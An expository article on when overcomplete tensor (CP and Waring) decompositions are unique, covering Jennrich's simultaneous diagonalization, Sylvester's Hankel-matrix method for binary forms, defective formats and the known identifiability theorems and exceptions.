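# Uniqueness and recovery of tensor decompositions with more components than dimensions

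## What does it mean for a tensor decomposition to be unique when it has more components than dimensions?

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a block of numbers T(i,j,k) has three. Decomposing a tensor means writing it as a sum of terms, each a product of vectors. Frank Hitchcock introduced the idea in 1927, and researchers rediscovered it several times, notably in psychometrics. Statisticians and computer scientists now use it to estimate quantities they cannot observe directly, such as the topics behind a collection of documents or the centres of several overlapping clouds of data points.

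Tensor decomposition is useful because a tensor with three or more indices often determines its components, which a matrix almost never does. This can hold even when there are more components than dimensions along a side of the array, where most intuition from linear algebra fails. Neural networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is one reason to study this case.

Some vocabulary first. The number of indices is the *order* of the tensor, and the number of values an index takes is its *side length* n. A *rank-one term* of order three is an outer product a⊗b⊗c, the array whose (i,j,k) entry is aᵢbⱼcₖ; the vectors a, b and c are its *components*. A *CP decomposition* (for "canonical polyadic") writes a tensor as a sum of r rank-one terms,

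T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂ + … + aᵣ⊗bᵣ⊗cᵣ,

and the smallest r for which this is possible is the *rank* of T. With two indices this is the ordinary rank of a matrix.

The rank of an n×n×n tensor can be larger than n, though it is at most n² because the tensor is a stack of n matrices, each of rank at most n. A decomposition with r > n components is *overcomplete*. Its components cannot be linearly independent in n dimensions, which is enough to make many standard arguments fail.

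Any decomposition can be rewritten without changing T by reordering its terms, or by doubling a and halving b within a term. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) allows for both by comparing whole terms. It defines a decomposition into r terms as *unique* if every other way of writing T with r terms uses the same r rank-one tensors, possibly in a different order. Uniqueness in this sense implies that r is the rank of T. If T had a decomposition with r − 1 terms, one could split any of them into fractions t and 1 − t of itself, and each t would give another r-term decomposition.

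### Why matrices fail and a third index helps

The 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of (1,0)(1,0)ᵀ and (0,1)(0,1)ᵀ. It is also 1/25 times the sum of (3,4)(3,4)ᵀ and (4,−3)(4,−3)ᵀ, because the diagonal entries of that sum are 9 + 16 and 16 + 9, and the off-diagonal entries are 12 − 12. Any pair of perpendicular unit vectors works equally well, so the possible decompositions form a circle.

Every matrix M of rank r ≥ 2 likewise has many decompositions into r rank-one terms. If the vectors of one decomposition are the columns of U and V, then M = UVᵀ. For any invertible r×r matrix R, the product (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) also equals M, and the columns of UR can be very different from those of U. When R is a rotation, people call this the rotation problem. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a table of exam scores. Suppose that every score is a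 student's verbal ability times the verbal demand of the test, plus the same product for quantitative ability. The table then has rank two, and a statistician can discover that two abilities explain the scores. But the table doesn't determine which student is strongest quantitatively, because different decompositions rank the students differently.

Now suppose each exam has a written and an oral part, and the two abilities count differently in each. The two resulting tables form a tensor whose third index has length two. The same student and test vectors must fit both tables, with only the weights changing.

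In the identity example, adding a second slice can make the decomposition unique. Let the first slice be the identity and the second the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) produce both slices, with weights 1 and 1 for the first and 1 and 2 for the second. The rival pair (3,4) and (4,−3) cannot produce the second slice. With weights s and t, the off-diagonal entry is 12(s − t), which is zero only when s = t, and equal weights produce only multiples of the identity. Every other pair fails too, because vectors that produce both slices must be eigenvectors of the second, and a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 has only two eigenvector directions. If the second slice had been another multiple of the identity, it would have added no information, because the decomposition is unique only when the weights of the two terms change by different factors between slices.

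### Simultaneous diagonalization

That eigenvector argument extends to an algorithm, often called Jennrich's algorithm. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) traces it to a 1970 paper by Harshman, who credited Jennrich. The algorithm takes an n×n×n tensor T that is a sum of r terms uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ with unknown vectors.

1. Draw two random vectors p and q. Add up the slices of T along the third index with the entries of p as weights, and call the resulting matrix P. Do the same with q to get Q. Every slice is a combination of the same r matrices uᵢvᵢᵀ, so P = UDVᵀ and Q = UEVᵀ, where D and E are diagonal and hold the inner products ⟨p,wᵢ⟩ and ⟨q,wᵢ⟩.
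2. Multiply P by the pseudoinverse of Q, which is the ordinary inverse when Q has one. The V's cancel and leave UDE⁻¹U⁺, where U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are the vectors uᵢ, and the eigenvalue of uᵢ is ⟨p,wᵢ⟩/⟨q,wᵢ⟩.
3. Form the transpose of Q⁺P in the same way. Now the U's cancel, and the eigenvectors are the vectors vᵢ.
4. Pair each u with the v that has the same eigenvalue. (Vijayaraghavan's text describes the paired eigenvalues as reciprocals. With the matrices multiplied as here, which is also how he multiplies them, they are equal.)
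5. With the pairs in hand, T = Σ uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ is a system of linear equations in the remaining vectors wᵢ. Solve it.

If the components are orthonormal and the tensor is symmetric, one random combination is enough, because it is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors are the components (Tian, 2021, *Tensor decomposition*). The second combination is needed when the components are not orthogonal.

The steps also prove uniqueness. P and Q depend only on T and the random weights, so any other decomposition with r terms must produce the same P and Q, and hence the same eigenvectors. The argument requires that the vectors uᵢ are linearly independent, the vectors vᵢ are linearly independent, and no two of the wᵢ are proportional. The last condition ensures that random weights make the eigenvalues distinct, which is the only reason for using them. Vijayaraghavan also gives a version for noisy tensors,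 in which the algorithm tolerates less error as the u's or v's come closer to linear dependence or two w's come closer to being parallel. This version takes some work because eigenvectors are much more sensitive to noise than eigenvalues.

The cancellation in step 2 requires r to be at most n. The V's cancel only if the r columns of V are linearly independent, and an n-dimensional space has at most n linearly independent vectors. Counting eigenvectors also gives this limit, though more crudely, because an n×n matrix with distinct eigenvalues has n eigenvector directions, so the procedure cannot return more than n components.

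A small example shows what goes wrong. Let T be the sum of a⊗a⊗a over the three vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in the plane. Its two slices are the matrices P, with rows (2,1) and (1,1), and Q, with rows (1,1) and (1,2). Then PQ⁻¹ has rows (3,−1) and (1,0), and its eigenvalues are (3 ± √5)/2. Its eigenvectors are roughly (1, 0.38) and (1, 2.62), and neither is a multiple of any of the three original vectors.

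The algorithm's output is still correct, because those two directions, with suitable weights, decompose T exactly. T has rank two, so the three-term sum is not its shortest decomposition. No algorithm could recover the three vectors from T, because T has too few entries to determine them. In larger tensors, the limit r ≤ n applies only to this method. For example, a theorem of Kruskal proves uniqueness for some overcomplete tensors of order three.

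### Symmetric tensors as polynomials

To find an overcomplete tensor that does determine its components, and to check it by hand, it helps to switch from arrays to polynomials. A *symmetric* tensor is one whose entries do not change when the indices trade places. Multiply each entry by the matching variables and add everything up:

f(x) = Σ T(i,j,k) xᵢxⱼxₖ.

The result is a homogeneous polynomial, meaning that all its terms have the same degree, which here is the order of the tensor. Its coefficients determine the tensor's entries. A term a⊗a⊗a becomes ⟨a,x⟩³, the cube of a linear form, so decomposing a symmetric tensor into symmetric CP terms amounts to writing a polynomial as a sum of powers of linear forms. Algebraists call this a Waring decomposition, after the number-theoretic problem of writing integers as sums of powers.

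In two variables the bookkeeping is light. Write a polynomial of degree d as

f(x,y) = Σ C(d,j) aⱼ x^(d−j) y^j,

where C(d,j) is the binomial coefficient and j runs from 0 to d. The numbers a₀, …, a_d are the scaled coefficients. They are exactly the tensor entries: C(d,j) positions in the array share the value aⱼ, which is where the binomial comes from. A pure power (αx + βy)^d has scaled coefficients α^(d−j)β^j, a geometric progression with ratio β/α. Decomposing f into powers thus means splitting a short sequence of numbers into a sum of geometric progressions.

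### Three directions in two dimensions

The polynomial x⁵ + y⁵ + (x+y)⁵ corresponds to a tensor of order five and side length two. Its 32 entries are all 1, except for two opposite corners, which are 2. The three terms point in the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the same directions that could not be recovered from the order-three tensor. The decomposition is overcomplete because it has three components in two dimensions. The polynomial's scaled coefficients are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, and the problem is to recover the three directions from these six numbers.

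J. J. Sylvester solved it in 1851. *Some new canonical forms for polynomials* (2012) reprints his later recollection that he worked out the theory in one evening, *Some new canonical forms for polynomials* being also the place to learn that he did it "with a decanter of port wine to sustain nature's flagging energies". The method arranges the coefficients in a matrix that is constant along its antidiagonals, a Hankel matrix:

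```
2  1  1  1
1  1  1  1
1  1  1  2
```

Its kernel consists of the vectors (c₀,c₁,c₂,c₃) that every row sends to zero. Subtracting the second row from the first gives c₀ = 0, subtracting it from the third gives c₃ = 0, and the second row then leaves c₁ + c₂ = 0. The kernel is the line through (0, 1, −1, 0). Read these four numbers as the coefficients of a cubic, c₀x³ + c₁x²y + c₂xy² + c₃y³, and the result is

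x²y − xy² = xy(x − y).

This cubic is zero only in the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), which are the three components. Matching coefficients then determines the weights. Since a₁ = 1, (x+y)⁵ has weight 1, and since a₀ = a₅ = 2, that leaves weight 1 each for x⁵ and y⁵.

*On the length of binary forms* (Reznick, 2010) gives an elementary proof that this works. Let h be a cubic with coefficient vector c = (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃). Each row of the Hankel matrix of a single power (αx + βy)⁵ is a multiple of (α³, α²β, αβ², β³), so its product with c is a multiple of h(α,β). If h vanishes at (α,β), then c is in the kernel of that matrix. The Hankel matrix of a sum is the sum of the Hankel matrices, so if h vanishes at all three directions of a three-term decomposition of f, then c is in the kernel of the Hankel matrix of f.

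The decomposition is also unique, because the kernel contains only one cubic up to scaling. Any second decomposition into three fifth powers would give a cubic in the kernel, so it would have the same directions and therefore the same weights. A decomposition with only two terms is impossible. Its directions would be the roots of a quadratic, and multiplying that quadratic by x and by y would give two independent cubics in a one-dimensional kernel.

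Reznick also reaches the same conclusion without a Hankel matrix. Any d + 1 powers of degree d in two variables, with pairwise different directions, are linearly independent, which follows from a Vandermonde determinant. Subtracting one decomposition from another gives a linear relation among powers, so two different decompositions of the same form, with s and t terms, must satisfy s + t ≥ d + 2. In degree five they must have at least seven terms between them, so a form cannot have two different decompositions with three terms each.

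Both arguments apply only to decompositions into fifth powers, but the definition of uniqueness also allows rank-one terms built from five different vectors. Simultaneous diagonalization handles these terms too. If we group the five indices into two pairs and a single index, the array becomes a 4×4×2 tensor with terms (a⊗a)⊗(a⊗a)⊗a. The three vectors a⊗a are linearly independent even though the three vectors a are not, so the conditions for uniqueness hold at r = 3, and we don't need to assume that the terms of a competing decomposition are symmetric.

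### Why a lower degree is not enough

Each term (αx + βy)^d has two free parameters, α and β, so three terms have six. A homogeneous polynomial of degree d in two variables has d + 1 coefficients, so matching them gives d + 1 equations.

| Degree | Coefficients | Unknowns in three terms | Spare unknowns | What becomes of x^d + y^d + (x+y)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Has rank two, with the rotation problem on top |
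| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Has rank two, as a sum of two other cubes |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | Has rank three, with infinitely many decompositions |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Has rank three, with one decomposition |

Over the complex numbers, a system of polynomial equations with more unknowns than equations has infinitely many solutions if it has any. Rescaling accounts for only finitely many of them, because only finitely many common factors can multiply α and β without changing the power. The remaining solutions are different decompositions, so in degrees two, three and four the polynomial does not determine the original directions.

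Degree four is the instructive case, because there the rank is already right and the components still escape. One can check by expanding that

9·[x⁴ + y⁴ + (x+y)⁴] = (x−y)⁴ + (x+2y)⁴ + (2x+y)⁴.

The two triples have no direction in common, but both sides equal 18(x² + xy + y²)². In coordinates where x² + xy + y² is the squared distance from the origin, the three directions in each triple lie 60 degrees apart, and rotating all three by the same angle leaves the sum of fourth powers unchanged. This order-four decomposition therefore has the same rotation problem as matrices, and the angle is the one spare unknown in the table.

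The pattern holds for almost all polynomials in two variables. In *The Waring Problem of Complex Binary Forms*, Huang, Miao and Ye (2025) give elementary proofs that a typical polynomial of odd degree 2r − 1 or even degree 2r − 2 has rank r, with a single decomposition in the odd case and infinitely many in the even case. For r = 3, these degrees are five and four.

Having fewer equations than unknowns rules uniqueness out, but having equal numbers only suggests that there are finitely many solutions. We needed the kernel to show that the quintic has just one. The kernel method is harder to use with more variables, because a polynomial in three or more variables does not usually split into linear factors, so there is no cubic whose roots we can read off. *The Hitchhiker guide to* (2018) describes an extension by Brachat, Comon, Mourrain and Tsigaridas that uses a larger Hankel matrix, some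 of whose entries are initially unknown.

The answer can also depend on whether the components may be complex. Reznick's example is 3x⁵ − 20x³y² + 10xy⁴. Its Hankel matrix has the same 3×4 shape, and the kernel gives the cubic y(x² + y²), which has one real root and two imaginary ones. The polynomial equals x⁵ + (x+iy)⁵ + (x−iy)⁵, so its rank is three over the complex numbers, but it is five over the real numbers. A three-term decomposition with real components, such as x⁵ + y⁵ + (x+y)⁵, remains unique when complex components are allowed, because the uniqueness argument works over the complex numbers.

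### What one can ask for, and under what assumptions

For the quintic, one small computation answered every question. In general, answering one question may not answer the others, and Kothari and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Proving uniqueness means finding conditions on the components, preferably ones a computer can check quickly, that guarantee no other decomposition exists. Rank detection means working out r from the tensor. Decomposition means producing the components.

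All three appear in the example. The rank can be detected because every fifth power contributes a Hankel matrix of rank one, so a Hankel matrix of rank three shows that f needs at least three terms. The one-dimensional kernel proves uniqueness, and factoring the cubic finds the components. The map from f to its Hankel matrix is a *flattening*, a rule that turns a tensor into a matrix whose rank gives information about the tensor rank. For larger tensors, a mathematician may be able to prove that a decomposition is unique without having a practical way to find it. Rank detection is generally easier than decomposition, so a method that cannot detect the rank is unlikely to find the components.

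Computer scientists believe that no efficient method works on every tensor. Computing the rank of a tensor of order three or higher is NP-hard in the worst case, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all inputs would also solve a huge class of problems believed to be intractable. Kothari and colleagues cite Håstad's work of 1990 and a later paper by Hillar and Lim for such results. Vijayaraghavan adds that overcomplete decomposition is NP-hard in general. Positive results therefore rely on assumptions that rule out contrived inputs, and the differences between these assumptions matter a great deal when comparing the results.

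The weakest common assumption is that the components are *generic*. A statement holds for generic components if there is a fixed polynomial, not identically zero, such that the statement is true whenever the polynomial is nonzero at the components. The exceptions have measure zero, but they include the quintic 5x⁴y. Every cubic in the kernel of its Hankel matrix has y² as a factor, and therefore a repeated root. Writing this quintic as a sum of fifth powers takes five terms instead of three.

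A generic theorem does not settle any particular case, as x⁵ + y⁵ + (x+y)⁵ shows. The proof by Huang and colleagues uses a polynomial that has the determinant of the first three columns of the Hankel matrix as a factor. For this quintic the second and third columns are equal, so the determinant is zero and the quintic falls into the proof's exceptional set, but its decomposition is still unique. The determinant vanishes only because one of the terms is y⁵, which is a separate case in their formulas.

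Generic results also usually assume exact arithmetic, and "almost all" includes inputs whose decompositions can't be recovered in practice. Replacing x+y in the quintic with x+εy gives a unique decomposition for every nonzero ε. But when ε is tiny, the pair x⁵ + (x+εy)⁵ differs from the single term 2(x + εy/2)⁵ by only about ε²/2 in the scaled coefficients, so an error of that size in the data can make the two terms look like one.

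The *smoothed* setting deals with this by letting an adversary choose the components and then adding a small random perturbation to each vector. In Vijayaraghavan's version, the perturbation is Gaussian noise with variance ρ²/n in every coordinate. The algorithm must succeed with high probability over the perturbation, in time polynomial in n and 1/ρ, and must tolerate a small further error in the tensor itself. He describes the setting as the quantitative counterpart of genericity. He argues for it because components usually represent parameters of something real, such as the means of the groups in a population, and nobody chose those parameters to make an algorithm fail.

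Assuming *random* components is much stronger. Each vector is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the sphere. A theorem about generic components holds for random ones with probability one, but a theorem about random components may not hold for generic ones, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal to one another and generic vectors need not be. Some algorithms use this near-orthogonality to reach far higher ranks. It would not help with the quintic, because among any three directions in a plane, at least two are within 60 degrees of each other.

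## Up to what rank is the decomposition of almost every tensor unique?

The count of equations and unknowns that we used for polynomials in two variables also gives a limit for larger tensors. An n×n×n tensor has n³ entries. The vectors of a rank-one term a⊗b⊗c contain 3n numbers, but two of these are redundant, because one can rescale a and b freely and let c absorb the change. A sum of r terms therefore has r(3n − 2) free parameters. If this is more than n³, almost every such sum has infinitely many decompositions, as Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011) show in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*. Uniqueness is possible only when

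r ≤ n³/(3n − 2),

which is close to n²/3 for large n.

A symmetric tensor of order k has C(n+k−1, k) independent entries, and each term a⊗…⊗a has n parameters, so its ceiling is C(n+k−1, k)/n. Partially symmetric tensors lie in between, such as those in the format a⊗b⊗b, where only the last two indices are interchangeable. The ceilings for order three are as follows.

| Terms | Independent entries | Parameters per term | Ceiling at n = 10 | Ceiling at n = 100 |
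|---|---|---|---|---|
| a⊗b⊗c | n³ | 3n − 2 | 35.7 | 3,355.7 |
| a⊗b⊗b | n²(n+1)/2 | 2n − 1 | 28.9 | 2,537.7 |
| a⊗a⊗a | n(n+1)(n+2)/6 | n | 22 | 1,717 |

Simultaneous diagonalization works only up to r = n, so at n = 100 even the lowest of these limits allows 17 times as many components.

An n×n×n array of random complex numbers never has a unique decomposition if n is at least three. Strassen and Lickteig proved that almost every such array has rank n³/(3n − 2) rounded up, except at n = 3, where the rank is five. For n = 10 this means 36 terms, which have 1,008 parameters for 1,000 entries, and the extra parameters allow infinitely many decompositions. The two numbers cannot be equal for any n ≥ 3, because 3n − 2 divides 27n³ − 8 and so could divide n³ only if it also divided 8, which it does not. The uniqueness theorems therefore concern sums of fewer terms than a random array needs, and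 "almost every" refers to the choice of components in those terms.

### Defective formats

Staying below the ceiling does not guarantee uniqueness, because the parameters may not be independent. Geometers study this through the *secant variety*, the set of all sums of r rank-one terms together with their limits. (A limit can have higher rank. The quintic 5x⁴y, which needs five fifth powers, is the limit of [(x+εy)⁵ − x⁵]/ε as ε goes to 0.) The expected dimension of the secant variety is r(3n − 2), or n³ if that is smaller. If the actual dimension is lower, the format is *defective* at that rank, and almost every tensor in the variety has infinitely many decompositions. For example, five terms of format 4×4×3 have 45 parameters for 48 entries, but the resulting tensors fill only 44 dimensions, so each of them has a one-parameter family of decompositions.

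To find the dimension, move the components slightly and see where the tensor goes. A small change in the three vectors moves the term a⊗b⊗c in a direction

x⊗b⊗c + a⊗y⊗c + a⊗b⊗z,

and all such directions together form the *tangent space* at that term, which has dimension 3n − 2. Terracini's lemma, from 1911, states that for almost every sum of r terms, the tangent space of the secant variety is the span of the r individual tangent spaces. Its dimension is the rank of an explicit matrix. If one numerical choice of components gives the expected rank, then almost every choice does, because a determinant that is nonzero somewhere is a nonzero polynomial.

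A symmetric example is easy to check by hand. Almost every quartic in three variables is a sum of six fourth powers but not of five, even though a quartic has 15 coefficients and five fourth powers have 15 parameters. By Terracini's lemma, five are too few if some nonzero linear equation holds on all five tangent spaces. Such an equation corresponds to a nonzero quartic g, and it holds on the tangent space at ⟨a,x⟩⁴ exactly when all partial derivatives of g vanish at a. A quadratic form in three variables has six coefficients, so some nonzero quadratic q vanishes at all five points a. We can take g = q², because its derivatives vanish wherever q does. The five tangent spaces therefore span only 14 of the 15 dimensions.

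Alexander and Hirschowitz proved in 1995 that very few symmetric formats of order three or more behave like this. Galuppi and Mella (2016) restate the list in *Identifiability of homogeneous polynomials and Cremona Transformations*: quartics in three, four and five variables at ranks 5, 9 and 14, and cubics in five variables at rank 7.

### Finitely many decompositions, or one

If a format is not defective and r is below the ceiling, almost every sum of r terms has finitely many decompositions, but it can have more than one. For example, almost every sum of nine sixth powers in three variables has exactly two decompositions, even though the format is not defective. Sextics in three variables have 28 coefficients and nine sixth powers have 27 parameters, so we expect one sextic whose derivatives vanish at all nine points. A cubic has ten coefficients, so there is one cubic through the nine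 points, and its square is the only such sextic.

*Sample Complexity of Low-rank Tensor Recovery from Uniformly Random Entries* (Hamaguchi and Tanigawa, 2024) relates this difference to the one between local and global rigidity. Two triangles of rigid bars that share an edge cannot flex in the plane, so the framework is locally rigid. It is not globally rigid, because folding one triangle over the shared edge gives a different framework with the same bars. One can detect flexing directly from tangent spaces, but finding a folded copy requires another method.

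Chiantini and Ottaviani also used tangent spaces to prove uniqueness. Let T be a sum of r general rank-one terms, and let H be the span of their tangent spaces. Suppose that T has a second decomposition, which contains a new rank-one term y. By Terracini's lemma, H is the tangent space of the secant variety at T, whichever decomposition of T is used, so H must also contain the tangent space at y. If the r original terms are the only rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces lie in H, then T has no second decomposition, and the format is *not tangentially weakly defective* at rank r.

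Finding every rank-one tensor with this property means solving nonlinear equations, and the first version of the test ran out of memory at n = 8. Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2013), in *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors*, replaced these equations with linear algebra near a single term. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014) worked out the justification in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*. Suppose again that T has a second decomposition. Changing the weights of the terms in that second decomposition changes T but not H. The terms of the first decomposition then have to move as well, and their tangent spaces stay inside H throughout. Each original term therefore lies on a curve of rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces are in H. To rule out a second decomposition, it is enough to show that no such curve passes through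 the first term.

For 35 terms in a 10×10×10 tensor, the test runs as follows.

1. Choose 35 rank-one tensors at random. The first can be e⊗e⊗e with e = (1,0,…,0), since a change of coordinates brings any term into this form.
2. Write down 28 independent tangent directions for each term as the columns of a 1,000×980 matrix, and compute its rank. If the rank is below 980, stop, because either the format is defective or the choice was unlucky.
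3. If the rank is 980, find the 20 independent linear equations that hold on H. The coefficients of each equation form a 10×10×10 array K.
4. The tangent space at a⊗b⊗c lies in H exactly when every K gives zero after one inserts any two of the three vectors a, b and c in their places. Differentiate these conditions at the first term. Each K contributes a 27×27 matrix, whose nonzero entries are entries of K with exactly one index equal to 1.
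5. Put the 20 matrices side by side and compute the rank of the resulting 27×540 matrix. Apart from rescaling, a rank-one tensor can move in 27 directions. If the rank is 27, every one of them violates a condition, so there is no curve through the first term. Almost every sum of 35 terms then has a unique decomposition.

Chiantini and colleagues ran these steps in arithmetic modulo 127, which avoids rounding errors. A matrix with full rank modulo a prime also has full rank over the complex numbers, so a successful run is a proof even though it starts from random points.

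The test can fail even when the decomposition is unique. For the format 8×3×3×2 at rank 11, the last matrix would need rank 12 to pass but cannot have rank above 10. In this case, the rank-one tensors that touch H form a separate linear space through each term, and Chiantini and colleagues show that these spaces are too independent of one another to allow a second decomposition. The same researchers found 973 formats of this kind. The test also cannot handle a rank at which the number of parameters equals the number of entries, because H is then the whole space and every rank-one tensor touches it.

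### How far the theorems reach at order three

Kruskal's theorem, the most famous uniqueness result, covers almost every n×n×n tensor of rank up to (3n − 2)/2. This bound exceeds n but grows only linearly, while the upper limit on rank for uniqueness grows like n². Strassen closed most of the gap for some tensor formats in 1983.

Chiantini and Ottaviani proved uniqueness up to a quarter of 4^m, where 2^m is the largest power of two that does not exceed n. That is n²/4 if n is itself a power of two, and always at least (n+1)²/16. The powers of two come from the proof, which splits the tensor into smaller blocks, places some of the terms in each, and applies the tangency test to the blocks. Bocci and colleagues improved the bound by separating a single slice from the others, in an argument they describe as essentially Strassen's. For n ≥ 4 they obtain uniqueness up to

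r ≤ n³/(3n − 2) − n.

This has the same leading term n²/3 as the ceiling. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (Casarotti and Mella, 2019) uses a different method to prove uniqueness for every rank below n³/(3n − 2) rounded down, which closes nearly all of the remaining gap.

| Result for n×n×n tensors | Ranks covered | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal | Up to (3n − 2)/2 | 14 | 149 |
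| Chiantini and Ottaviani | Up to 4^m/4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Bocci and colleagues | Up to n³/(3n − 2) − n | 25 | 3,255 |
| Casarotti and Mella | Below n³/(3n − 2) rounded down | 34 | 3,354 |
| Chiantini and colleagues, by computer | All below the ceiling, for n ≤ 24 and n ≠ 4 | 35 | Not tested |

At n = 100, the only rank between the theorem's bound and the upper limit is 3,355. For practical purposes, the question is settled for n × n × n tensors.

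The computer check covered all formats with at most 15,000 entries, of any order and with equal or unequal sides. Apart from formats already known to fail, uniqueness held in all 75,993 of them up to the highest rank below the ceiling. For example, almost every 10×10×10×10 tensor that is a sum of 270 terms has a unique decomposition.

The known exceptions include a large family of formats in which one side is much longer than the others. For example, a rank-five decomposition of a 3×3×6 tensor has 50 parameters for 54 entries, but it is not unique. The tensor's six slices are 3×3 matrices, and they span a five-dimensional space that contains the five matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ. A general five-dimensional space of 3×3 matrices contains exactly six rank-one matrices, up to scaling. Any five of the six can serve as the terms, so there are six decompositions. At rank four, the slices span a smaller space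 that contains only the four original rank-one matrices, so the decomposition is unique. Bocci and colleagues analyse the whole family and show that if a and b are at least three and c ≥ (a−1)(b−1) + 2, almost every a×b×c tensor of rank up to (a−1)(b−1) has a unique decomposition. Above that rank uniqueness fails, however large c is.

For higher orders, Bocci and colleagues also prove a lemma that extends uniqueness from one format to a larger one with an extra index, so a computer check of a small case proves uniqueness for infinitely many formats. They use it to prove uniqueness up to 99.97% of the ceiling for 2×2×…×2 tensors with 12 or more indices. Casarotti and Mella later proved uniqueness for such tensors with seven or more indices at every rank up to the ceiling, except possibly the last.

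### Symmetric tensors

Symmetric tensors form a set of measure zero among all tensors, so the theorems for n×n×n arrays do not apply to them. *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2015) completed the proof of a separate theorem for the symmetric case. For every order k ≥ 3 and every r strictly below C(n+k−1, k)/n, almost every sum of r powers of linear forms has a unique decomposition into such powers, with three exceptions. Ballico, Mella and others had already proved this for order four and above and for most cubics, and the 2015 paper proved the remaining cases. At order three, the theorem gives uniqueness up to rank 21 for n = 10 and rank 1,716 for n = 100. Like the kernel argument for the quintic, it establishes uniqueness only among symmetric decompositions.

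One of the three exceptions, cubics in six variables at rank nine, was missing from the standard lists until Vannieuwenhoven ran the tangency test on all reasonably small formats. In the paper, Ottaviani takes responsibility for the omission because he had summarised earlier theorems without noticing that one of them assumed order at least four. Ranestad and Voisin had meanwhile proved that these cubics have two decompositions. Small cases are therefore worth checking by computer even when a theorem seems to cover them.

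The next table puts these exceptions beside those for tensors without symmetry, leaving out the formats with one very long side.

| Format | Ceiling | Rank at which uniqueness fails | Decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×3 | 5.3 | 5 | Infinitely many |
| 4×4×4 | 6.4 | 6 | Two |
| 6×6×3 | 8.3 | 8 | Finitely many, at least six |
| 2×2×2×2×2 | 5.3 | 5 | Two |
| n×n×2×2 | Just above 2n − 1 | 2n − 1 | Infinitely many |
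| Sextics in three variables | 9.3 | 9 | Two |
| Quartics in four variables | 8.75 | 8 | Two |
| Cubics in six variables | 9.3 | 9 | Two |

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees use 4×4×4 tensors whose indices run over the four nucleotides of DNA. Such a tensor with six terms does not determine its components.

If the symmetric ceiling is a whole number, as it is at order three for n = 10 and n = 100, one can also ask about the ceiling itself. There the parameters match the coefficients, so almost every symmetric tensor is a sum of that many powers, usually in finitely many ways. Galuppi and Mella proved that the number of ways is one in only three situations:

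- polynomials of odd degree 2r − 1 in two variables, at rank r, which includes the quintics that Sylvester decomposed;
- cubics in four variables, at rank five;
- quintics in three variables, at rank seven.

Mathematicians knew all three a century ago, and the new result is that there are no others. A typical cubic in ten variables is therefore a sum of 22 cubes in more than one way, although almost every sum of 21 cubes has only one such decomposition. Among tensors without symmetry, the 2×n×n tensors of rank n are a familiar case where the decomposition is almost always unique at the highest rank that parameter counting allows. Simultaneous diagonalization recovers their components.

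### From non-defectivity to uniqueness

In every row of the table of exceptions, uniqueness fails only at the highest rank below the ceiling. With one more term, the parameters outnumber the entries, so there are infinitely many decompositions. Casarotti and Mella noticed this pattern in all known examples and used it to develop a method.

Exchanging terms gives some intuition for the pattern. Suppose that almost every sum of r terms has exactly two decompositions, and take a sum of r + 1 terms. Swapping any r of them for their alternative gives a new decomposition of the whole sum. We can then swap a different r terms from the new list, and repeating this produces infinitely many decompositions unless the swaps keep returning to earlier lists. This is not a proof, and the actual argument studies the sets along which H touches the rank-one tensors. But it suggests why non-uniqueness at rank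 r should produce infinitely many decompositions at rank r + 1. If r + 1 is still below the ceiling, this means that the format is defective. So one can prove uniqueness at rank r by proving that the format is not defective at rank r + 1.

Casarotti and Mella needed r to be fairly large for this. Massarenti and Mella (2022) removed that condition in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*. They require only that r + 1 terms have no more parameters than there are entries, that the format is not defective at rank r + 1, and that the tangent space changes as one moves along the set of rank-one tensors. Every tensor format of order three or more meets the last condition. The first condition is necessary. For example, sextics in three variables are not defective at rank ten, but ten terms have 30 parameters for 28 coefficients, and at rank nine there are two decompositions.

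This theorem makes uniqueness much easier to prove, because dimensions are easier to compute than numbers of decompositions and geometers had been collecting results on defectivity for decades. Lickteig proved the defectivity result for n×n×n tensors in 1985. However, the method does not cover the last rank below the ceiling, which is where the exceptions occur.

### Partially symmetric tensors

For partially symmetric formats, the results depend heavily on how often each vector repeats. *Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties* (Abo, Brambilla and colleagues, 2024) proves that a format with two or more different vectors is never defective if each vector appears at least three times in every term, as in a⊗a⊗a⊗b⊗b⊗b. Massarenti and Mella's theorem then gives uniqueness for ranks up to one less than the rounded-down ceiling. If one further vector appears only once, the bound is slightly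 lower. For the simplest such format, a⊗b⊗b⊗b, Casarotti and Mella had already proved uniqueness up to rank 109 when both vectors have length ten, where the ceiling is 115.8.

Formats in which a vector appears exactly twice are harder, because several of them are defective and an inductive proof has to avoid those. Massarenti and Mella found that polynomials of degree two in each of three pairs of variables are another exception among these formats. They have 27 coefficients, each term has four parameters, and at rank six there are exactly two decompositions.

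The order-three format a⊗b⊗b belongs to this harder group. Let p be the length of a and q the length of b. The ceiling is then

R = p·q(q+1) / (2(p + q − 1)).

Casarotti and Mella prove uniqueness for every rank below R rounded down, but only when q is very large compared with p. If p is 10, q must be at least 352. Massarenti and Mella also give a bound for all partially symmetric formats, but it is of little use here because for p = q = n it is roughly n/4, below the side length.

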